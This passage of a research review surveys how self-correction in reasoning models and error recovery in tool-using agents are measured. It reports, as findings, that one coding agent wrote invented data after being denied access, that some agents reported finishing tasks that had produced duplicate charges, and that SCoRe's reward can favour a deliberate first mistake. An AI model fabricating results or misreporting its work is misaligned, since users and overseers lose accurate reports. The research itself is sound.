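| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's gain is the largest but also the least certain. Its percentages are consistent with a sample of only 44 traces and five repairs, and its visible traces averaged 105 characters per puzzle, so most of its reasoning was probably hidden. The comparison covers only traces with an identifiable first and final answer, which can be unrepresentative. Doubao 2.1 Pro was right in 86.4 percent of such traces but on only 41.2 percent of all the puzzles.

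### Training on more reflection

Models trained on long traces full of reflection score higher. Kang and colleagues tested whether the reflection explains this by ablating the training data. They took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut each one after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the trace then wrote a final answer from each cut. This produced six datasets, which they trimmed to 28 million tokens each and used to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

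Training on Qwen3-8B traces with six candidate answers instead of one raised accuracy by 4.05 points. Kang and colleagues divided this gain into the part already present at the first candidate answer and the part that came after it. They divided the change in accuracy from reinforcement learning in the same way for two models.

| Change in training | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain from later reflection |
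|---|---|---|
| Six answers per trace instead of one | 3.75 points | 0.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 7-billion-parameter model | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, 32-billion-parameter model | 4.6 points | 0.3 points |

More than 90 percent of each accuracy gain was already present in the model's first answer. So a method named after reflection can raise accuracy while hardly improving the model's ability to revise its answers. Before crediting a gain to the mechanism a method is named after, researchers have to measure that mechanism directly, in this case by counting how many wrong answers the model later corrected.

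The datasets had the same number of tokens, so the one-answer dataset had 6,754 problems and the six-answer dataset only 3,405. The longer traces did better despite covering about half as many problems. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

The cut traces also contained little correction to imitate, because the answer at every cut was right. In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues used about 6,000 problems for which they had one trace with a real correction and one with only confirmations. They varied the training mix from all of one kind to all of the other. The chance that a right answer followed a wrong one stayed between 5.0 and 5.9 percent for Llama and between 3.6 and 4.6 percent for Qwen, with no clear trend. Imitating corrections did not teach these models to correct, at least at this scale.

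### Changes of strategy

A model can also change its approach without stating a new answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that they trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o labelled a trace as containing a shift if the model signalled a rethink, with a word such as "wait", and then changed strategy.

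A shift appeared in 6.31 percent of traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57 percent of traces with a shift and 16.44 percent of traces without one. Much of that gap comes from pooling the tasks, since about 83 percent of the shifts were in Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On maths alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, and adjusting for differences in the problems reduced that gap from 18.4 points to 8.3.

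A model may change strategy because its first approach is failing, so even the smaller gap doesn't show that shifts do harm. The result does count against using shifts as a sign of successful self-correction.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had more success when they triggered the reconsideration themselves. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered, they queried it again with a cue telling it to wait, reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. It rose by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour. The gains were larger on the fifth of items where the model had been most uncertain, judged by how widely it spread its probability over possible next words.

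On maths, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. Given the initial accuracy, those are 23.3 percent of the wrong answers and 22.8 percent of the right ones. These rates are almost equal, so revision helped only because the model's first answer was wrong two thirds of the time. That may also be why uncertainty works as a trigger for revision.

### Removing the word "Wait"

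Adding "Wait" after a planted error often helped models without long reasoning traces. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*. Their method, NoWait, makes it almost impossible for a model to generate "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words in its reasoning trace. The model's weights stay the same, so this is an ablation at inference. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

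| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit self-reflection is not essential for advanced reasoning, but banning the words that signal it does not remove the behaviour. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and checked its solution against both equations without announcing it. The list of banned words also includes ordinary ones such as "but", "now" and "any", so the ablation affects more than reflection. Answers that ran past 32,768 tokens counted as wrong, so shorter traces could also raise the score by letting more answers finish within the limit.

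The three models in the table were all trained with reinforcement learning. Smaller Qwen3 models, trained to imitate other models' reasoning traces, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025. Their reasoning seems to depend more on the banned words.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, intervened on the model's activations instead of its vocabulary. They averaged the activations just before the word "wait", subtracted the average for the same preceding tokens where no reflection followed, and used the difference to increase or decrease reflection. Increasing it improved accuracy by up to 12 percent, and decreasing it shortened the output by more than 32 percent without much loss of accuracy. The second result is consistent with NoWait's results, which also showed that models can do with less reflection. The accuracy gains suggest that some reflection is useful, but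 longer traces could also explain them.

### Training a model to revise its first attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes training self-correction directly. The model answers, receives a message that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both answers, but the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged rather than to correct itself.

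Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, it rewards correct second attempts while a penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. In the second stage, it trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

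The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH, as percentages of all problems. Kumar and colleagues did not report the two kinds of change for the version trained on single answers.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Imitation of paired answers, including right–right pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
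| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | – | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy by 23 points, from 41.4 to 64.4 percent, but 7.4 of those points come from better first attempts rather than self-correction. The other 15.6 are the improvement in net gain between attempts, from −11.2 to +4.4, which Kumar and colleagues report as their main result. Of these, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The untrained model's 11.2-point loss also depends on how it was asked to revise, since with Self-Refine it lost only 1.0 point. The model trained on single answers scored 61.8 percent without revising, 2.6 points (13 problems) below SCoRe's second attempt.

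Reporting only the net gain would be misleading too, because a model can increase it by doing worse on the first attempt. Two right attempts get a reward of 2, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one gets $1 + \alpha$. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, which gives a deliberate mistake followed by a correction the higher reward. MATH results show no sign of this, since first attempts scored 60.0 percent with or without the bonus. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly worse than the untrained model's (52.4 against 53.7 percent), but its second attempts were much better (64.6 against 56.7). Both scores are needed to show that most of the gain came from better second attempts.

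Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, make a similar separation for models that face an opposing argument. They retrained SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B and put 327 questions to each model, along with arguments from 17 challengers. Either side could be right or wrong, which gives four situations. If $\pi_m$ is the share of items in situation $m$ and $r_m$ is the share of those on which the model ends up right, the change in final accuracy is

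$$\sum_m \Delta\pi_m\, r_m^{\text{base}} + \sum_m \pi_m^{\text{trained}}\, \Delta r_m$$

The left-hand sum is the gain from reaching easier situations, mainly through better first answers. The right-hand sum, the decision term, is the gain from deciding better within each situation. For SCoRe, the decision term was −1.3 points on Qwen and +0.2 on Gemma, neither significantly above zero. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method trains a model to argue against its answer, judge the argument and answer again. Its decision terms were +11.1 and +14.8.

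Despite that gain, training made Qwen worse at correcting its wrong answers when the challenger was right. The share it ended up getting right in those cases fell from 84.1 to 53.3 percent, while the share of right answers it kept against a wrong challenger rose from 53.3 to 88.9 percent. The test also favours the new method, since SCoRe never trained on opposing arguments.

These methods revise complete answers. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) instead trains self-correction within the reasoning trace, where a model can use one step to flag the previous step as wrong and the next to replace it.

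### Errors repaired before the first answer

Candidate-answer analysis misses any corrections a model makes before it first states an answer. Suppose a model working on the gift bags problem writes that 16 minus 4 is 11, changes it to 12 and then answers 24 dollars. The analysis records a correct first answer and no correction. Kang and colleagues found that first answers improved after training, which could be partly because the model got better at correcting itself before answering. In their main ablation, the text before the first answer didn't get longer. That is some evidence against this explanation, but a model can correct itself more without writing more.

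*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured these earlier repairs. The study split 1,260 traces from five models, three of them reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), into short steps. Language models then labeled each step and linked it to the earlier ones it used, checked or contradicted. Traces averaged 19.1 checks on intermediate steps and 6.1 on a final answer.

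When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64 percent of the time and the replacement was right 84 percent of the time. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer in 20 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the originals. This is the best evidence here that models correct themselves before answering, though most of the steps they "corrected" were already right. The labels are also imperfect, because a language model judged whether steps were correct and the automatic links scored an F1 of only 0.65 against human annotation.

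Most errors in the reasoning models' traces did not need correcting. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6 percent of wrong steps had no link to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 14.4 percent led to a wrong answer and 6.0 percent to a right one. A model can save an answer by dropping a bad approach without stating what was wrong, so even a count of explicit corrections may understate self-correction.

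However, a model can check its work often and rarely correct it. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify reflective steps in maths traces from four open models. It distinguished rethinking, where the model changes its strategy, from rechecking, where it verifies an intermediate result. About 85 to 95 percent of rechecks only confirmed the result. If that rate applied to the 19.1 local checks per trace, each trace would contain roughly one to three corrections. This estimate is rough because the two papers used different models and definitions. Still, correcting one or two steps could be enough to make the final answer right.

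Reflection also seems to work better before the first full solution than after it. Jiang and colleagues found 62.5 percent less reflection in the last solution than in the first in Qwen3-8B's traces. They also inserted messages telling the model that it had made an error early on. Within the first solution, the model properly corrected 67.1 percent of these errors. In later solutions, it mostly edited the text while continuing with the faulty logic, or refused to change anything. Because the model was told it had made an error, the 67.1 percent figure doesn't measure spontaneous correction.

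Measuring how often a model repairs errors in its intermediate steps requires traces with incorrect final answers as well as correct ones. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) sorts self-corrections by whether clear evidence or only suspicion prompted them, but it does so only in responses with correct final answers. A count based on these responses would miss cases where the model repaired a step, then undid the repair and answered incorrectly.

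Guo and colleagues include failures in their rebus study. They scored the state of the reasoning after each step by its leading answer, the clues used and how well the answer fitted those clues. Depending on the model, 7.7 to 60.2 percent of the better states reached during a revision were lost in later reasoning. No effective revision followed in 32.7 to 66.9 percent of traces where the model explicitly identified a conflict, so on these puzzles at least, the failure often came after the problem had been identified. These labels also came from language models, two of which agreed only moderately on individual revisions (an F1 of 76.7 percent).

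## How is recovery from mistakes measured in agents?

When an agent makes a mistake, it may already have sent an email or charged a card. To recover, it has to find out what the mistake changed and take further action to fix it.

Acting also gives agents external feedback that reasoning alone does not. A web page shows what the agent typed, and a failed tool call usually returns an error message. This feedback can name the bad argument, but it can also report success after a wrong action, as with the phone line in SecondChance. Error messages are common. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and found that 24,510 of 177,700 tool responses, about 14 percent, were errors.

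Task success is a poor measure of recovery. An agent can complete a task without correcting all its errors, as in nearly half of the successful AppWorld runs in SecondChance. It can also correct an error and still fail, because it makes another mistake or runs out of steps. Researchers therefore need to score whether the agent recovers from each error, as well as whether it completes the task.

### Onset, recognition and recovery

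In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) label up to three steps for each error. Onset is the step where the error first appears. Recognition is the earliest step where the agent acknowledges the error or clearly tries to correct it. Recovery is the earliest step where the recorded state shows that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone.

In one trace, an agent has to search for a flight on Delta Air Lines' website. At step 3 (onset), it selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. It notices the mistake at step 5 (recognition) and reopens the site at step 8 (recovery) to resume the search. The agent therefore took two steps to notice the error and three more to fix it.

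An agent can recover from a mistake without showing that it noticed the mistake. Suppose an agent has established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but it keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new. Eventually it selects the right product. Such cases fit the definition of recovery, but they are weak evidence that the agent detected its mistake, because nothing in the trace shows that it knew it was in a loop.

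### Counting natural errors

Duan and colleagues used these definitions to build ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 traces with 1,403 natural errors. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, including 172 that they did not visibly recognize. A count based only on admissions of error or targeted corrections would have missed nearly a quarter of the recoveries. The table shows the results for each agent, with the last column calculated from the others.

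| Model and tasks | Traces | Errors | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per 100 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) | 49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest recovery rate, but Kimi K2.5 left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer to begin with. A recovery rate doesn't measure how well an agent avoids mistakes. Like a repair rate, it is also hard to compare across models, because each model had its own errors to recover from. On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8, 64.4 and 52.7 percent, in the order of the table.

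The GPT-5 row is not comparable with the others. That agent did different tasks with different software, and its traces had no screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence for confirming a recovery.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently annotated each trace. For every error, they had to describe an observable state that would count as recovery, which makes the labels easier to check. Three researchers then checked every annotation separately. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and settled the labels by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. An error that both models missed could also have escaped review.

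Recovery scores also depend on how errors are counted. Repeated failed attempts to fix an error count as part of that error, but an error that returns after a confirmed recovery counts as a new one. An agent that makes and fixes the same error five times therefore gets credit for five recoveries.

### Errors that outlast the trace

An unrecovered error in ReInBench is one that the agent had not removed by the end of the trace. This is a real failure to recover if the agent announced that it had finished, but if a step limit stopped the run, we don't know whether the agent would have removed the error later.

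A step limit can lower the measured recovery rate by ending runs before the agent finishes its repairs, a problem statisticians call censoring. Suppose every repair takes ten steps, each run stops at step 30, and errors are equally likely at any step. With more time the agent would repair every error, but those made in the last ten steps count as unrecovered, so the measured recovery rate is about 67 percent.

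The median recovery in ReInBench took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, while the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. These figures cover only errors from which the agent recovered, so they probably understate how long a repair takes. A fairer measure would be the share of errors repaired within a set number of steps, for example five, excluding errors where a limit ended the run before the agent had taken that many.

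In most cases where annotators could see an agent notice an error, noticing it took about one step. The time from recognition to recovery varied much more and usually accounted for any long delay. Of the errors that agents visibly recognised on desktop tasks, they repaired 73.3 percent within two further steps.

### Does recovery cause success?

In the 727 ReInBench traces with at least one error, agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none.

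Duan and colleagues suggest that recovery supports task completion, which is plausible because an agent stuck at the browser's address bar can't find a flight. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference recovery caused. Easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to fix, and better models tend to fix more errors and complete more tasks. The groups also differ in their number of errors. A trace with one error can show only complete recovery or none, while partial recovery requires at least two errors, which are more likely on a hard task.

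Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by restoring an agent to the point just after an error, repairing the error in half of the runs, and comparing how often the agent finishes the task with and without the repair.

Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type and 47.5 percent of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents learn from earlier errors. But the first recovery also shows that the agent can fix that type of error, so it might have done equally well on the later ones without the earlier experience.

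### Loud and silent tool faults

Other studies plant the errors, usually in the agent's tool responses. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most trials, one tool call either produced an explicit error (a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter) or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent.

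A language model that did not know which trials had faults read the call, the result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated services with the state that the agent's model had reached in a run without a fault.

| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run | Extra steps |
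|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of the trials with wrong values. They also did so in 26.8 percent of the trials where the call had worked (the first row), so the other rows include some reports that would have happened anyway. If the false-alarm rate was the same in both conditions, agents detected about 44 percent of the wrong values.

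Similarly, a recovery rate of about 60 percent is close to the fault-free baseline, since two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, though all four would have seemed to do serious damage without the repeated fault-free runs for comparison.

However, the wrong value affected only what the agent read, not the underlying data. An agent could therefore tell the user the wrong bank balance and still count as recovered, as long as it changed nothing.

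Noticing a fault and recovering from it were also largely unrelated. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of the trials where they reported a problem and 55.7 percent of those where they did not. Noticing appeared to help somewhat when Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, but the benefit was no longer statistically significant once the analysis also accounted for differences between models.

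The three reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovery was about the same. A reasoning model might notice a fault while reasoning privately and not mention it, which this method would count as a miss. Kraishan also told a single pair of Claude models to check each result, but detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6 to 59.6 percent.

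Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found a larger gap between loud and silent faults. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. A fault is either loud (an explicit error) or silent (a wrong output), and it either disappears after one call or persists. When several tools can do the same job, the benchmark puts the fault in whichever one the agent picks first, so an agent cannot avoid it by luck. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of two models completed with the standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover.

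| Model and prompt | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong output, once | Wrong output, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

With no fault and the standard prompt, the two models completed 77.0 and 71.3 percent of tasks. The warning helped a great deal with wrong outputs, unlike Kraishan's instruction to check, perhaps because the warning also explained what to do. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only on tasks with a fault, so we can't tell from their results whether it also makes agents distrust correct outputs.

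ToolMaze also has a recovery rate, which covers only the runs that met the fault. Retrying, switching to another tool and, where no alternative exists, giving up all count as recovery. A separate recovery cost measures wasted steps. If the shortest route from the fault to the end takes $c^*$ calls and the agent takes $c$, the cost of a successful run is

$$1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}$$

An agent that makes eight calls when four would be enough has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1 whatever its length, so the average combines slow recoveries with failures. The average also includes runs that never encountered the fault, counting them as zero. The number of steps to recovery is easier to interpret.

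### The same error in a different place

How an agent responds to an error also depends on where the error message appears. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They planted three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the argument if it is wrong, and stop and tell the user if it lacks permission.

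When a tool call fails, an agent normally receives the error as the tool's response. Woo and colleagues compared this with a note that described the failed call, quoted the error and added one sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed. In one version, the note replaced the failed call and its result. In another, the failed call stayed and the note followed it in a new user message.

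When they saw only the normal error message after a temporary fault, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases. When a note replaced the failed call, those five almost always responded correctly to temporary faults and wrong arguments, even without the guidance. But replacing the call made Llama 3.3 70B much worse at handling permission errors. It correctly stopped in 95 percent of cases with the normal message, 2 percent when the note replaced the failed call, and 100 percent when a note with identical wording followed the call.

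The position of the note made a large difference for some models, but most of the others did about equally well with it in either position. Without the two Llama models that had the stopping problem, the average difference was 0.2 points or less.

These scores mostly measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error, because the guidance names the right action. The comparison between the two positions is still fair, since both contain the same advice. The comparison extends Chen and colleagues' finding that a false claim's label can change whether a model flags the claim.

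Woo and colleagues then built a program that detects failed calls and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, it raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, the changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points. The program helps with one decision, and Kraishan's measure may not show that improvement because it depends on the state at the end of a long task. Whether an added component appears to help can therefore depend on the benchmark.

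They also tried the program with a coding agent whose data service refused access. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a results file with invented data in the other 5. The agent could not recover in this test, so the right outcome was an honest report of failure. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks would not distinguish such a report from invented data.

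### When a failure record makes repetition more likely

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that error messages made six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat a failed call. The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools. Gumaan planted typical mistakes, such as a missing argument, in correct calls, then compared how likely each model was to write the faulty call before and after seeing it fail.

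If $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes call $a$ after transcript $C$, and $C'$ is the same transcript with the failed call and its error message added, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C')$$

A useful failure record gives a positive value, but the average for all six models was −17.4, which corresponds to raising the odds of each token in the failed call by a factor of about 2.8. The table's middle columns give the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls, one of them correct. The last column shows how often the model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always chose the most likely next token.

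| Model | Share before the failure | Share after the failure | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 14.2% | 87.5% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 11.7% | 75.3% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3% | 60.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6% | 29.6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9% | 24.6% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5.0% | 47.6% | 27% |

The average share rose from 6 to 54 percent. Exact repeats averaged 19 percent, but nearly all came from the three SmolLM2 models.

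The models seem to copy the failed call merely because it is in their context. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call, 83 percent of the effect remained.

Another explanation is that any recorded failure makes wrong calls more likely. As a control, Gumaan showed two of the models the failure of a different call, with its real error message. The log-probability of the original faulty call was 13.7 lower than when the models saw that call fail. The full effect for these two models averaged about 19, so most of it depended on seeing that particular call. The rest may also be copying, because the two faulty calls were variants of the same correct call and shared most of their text.

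Gumaan also let Qwen2.5 0.5B work through 24 tasks by itself, changing only how the system handled failed calls.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42% | 31% |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 33% | 80% |
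| Keep everything but block exact repeats | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition, because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same output for the same transcript. Blocking repeats nearly eliminated them but did not help the model solve more tasks. With the instruction, the model solved four more tasks, but repetition did not clearly fall. Less repetition therefore did not mean better recovery, at least for this very small model, which often wrote prose when it should have called a tool.

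Repeating a failed call can help if the fault is temporary. The faulty calls in Gumaan's study could never succeed, so retrying them was useless. Woo and colleagues tested temporary faults, and most of the larger models retried too rarely after them. If a benchmark has only one kind of fault, an agent can score well by always retrying or by never retrying, depending on the fault.

### Actions that happen twice

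Retrying an action is dangerous when the first attempt may have worked, as when a request to charge a customer times out but the charge may have gone through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a benchmark that measures how often agents repeat the action in such cases. LIMBO simulates services such as billing, email and social media, and logs every action that takes effect. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

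In the easiest cases, the agent can look up the list of charges, see the first one and stop. In some harder cases, the first request is still in progress when the agent checks, so the agent finds nothing and sends a second request, and both go through. In other hard cases, the network delivers a single request twice and the agent sees only a success message. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate charge for five of the nine models.

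| Model | Agent can check | Request still in progress | Network delivers it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

The first column mostly reflects how carefully the model checks, while the last mostly reflects how the tools are designed, because an agent can't react to a duplicate it never sees. The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise and ignore a second copy of the same request. When every relevant tool accepted such keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. A benchmark that pooled these cases would lower the model's score for faults the model could not have prevented.

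Task success rates barely reflect the problem of duplicates. In a comparison of ways to handle faults, Claude Opus 5.5 completed every task but avoided duplicates in only 77 percent of runs. Asking it to reflect after each tool error did not change that figure, and the same request lowered the figure for three other models by one to three points. In the main experiment, agents reported completing the task in 90 percent of the runs that produced a duplicate.

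These results come from tasks that explicitly asked for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12 to 22 percent in the cases where the agent could check.

### What an agent benchmark should report

No single score covers all of this. At a minimum, a benchmark needs five measures:

- **Recovery rate**: the share of errors that the agent removed, together with the number of errors per task and the number of runs that a limit cut short. For planted faults, the comparison should be with repeated runs that had no fault.
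- **Steps to recovery**: the number of steps from onset to recovery, with the time to recognition given separately where it is visible. Errors that the agent never repaired should appear in the distribution instead of dropping out of the median.
- **Repeated side effects**: the number of actions that took effect more often than they should have, including those the agent later reversed. This requires a log from the environment, since agents rarely report duplicates.
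- **Final success**: whether the task ended in the right state, and whether the agent's report to the user was true.
- **False alarms**: how often the agent treats a correct result as a problem, or undoes a correct action, in runs without a fault.

Other recent benchmarks cover more kinds of faults. Woo and colleagues describe ParaRecover, which tests whether agents can find and recover from errors when they call several tools at once, and Bench2Robust, which adds failures that call for a retry, a different tool or giving up. AgentChaos places faults in the connection to the language model, and success on the first attempt drops by as much as 50 points. Duan and colleagues mention GUI-RobustEval, which tests recovery in agents that use a graphical interface.

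### Frontier agents on real work

There is little direct evidence of how well the strongest agents recover from mistakes in real work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, compared with 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure only task success, so the newer model may have made fewer errors, repaired more of them, or both. LIMBO includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it uses simulated services and planted faults. ReInBench includes natural errors, but they come from older models.

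## Would the same compute spent on fresh attempts do as well?

A model can turn wrong answers into right ones just by answering again. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 50 easy problems and a 20 percent chance of solving each of 50 hard ones. On its first attempt, it solves 40 easy problems and 10 hard ones. It then makes a fresh attempt at all 100.

| First attempt | Easy problems | Hard problems | Outcomes that change on the fresh attempt |
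|---|---|---|---|
| 50 failures | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 become right (32%) |
| 50 successes | 40 | 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 become wrong (32%) |

Someone who mistook the second attempt for a revision would report repair and damage rates of 32 percent each, even though the model generated that attempt without using its first answers.

The same thing happens with any mix of problems. Write $p$ for the model's chance of solving a given problem, $E$ for an average over the problems, and $a = E[p]$ for its initial accuracy. A fresh attempt then has the rates

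$$r = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{1-a}, \qquad d = \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{a}$$

In the net-gain formula, both terms become $E[p(1-p)]$ and cancel. A fresh attempt gains nothing on average, however high its repair rate.

Fresh attempts become useful once there is a way to choose which answer to keep. A test that rejects wrong answers keeps the 16 repairs and prevents the 16 losses, which raises accuracy from 50 to 66 percent. Voting can also help if the wrong answers are spread over many values. An experimenter can credit a critique with a gain only after showing that fresh attempts with the same compute budget would have gained less.

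### When a test picks the winner

Researchers first made this comparison in detail in programming, because a computer can run each program against tests. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models explain why a program failed its tests and then rewrite it. They compared this with generating the same number of fresh programs, and counted a problem as solved if any program passed.

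Whether repair beat fresh attempts with GPT-4 depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. Starting from more varied programs helped more than repairing the same ones repeatedly. Repair did better on harder problems, where GPT-3.5 solved up to 34 percent more with repair than with fresh attempts. When people explained the errors in place of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3 to 52.6 percent.

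*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three complex coding agents, including Reflexion, with simple retries on the 164 problems of HumanEval. In one baseline, GPT-4 tried each problem up to five times at gradually higher temperatures, stopping when a program passed the example tests. This baseline's accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Reflexion cost over 50 percent more than the baseline, and an agent called LATS cost over 50 times more. The paper leaves open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that blind retries did at least about as well as repair in small code models.

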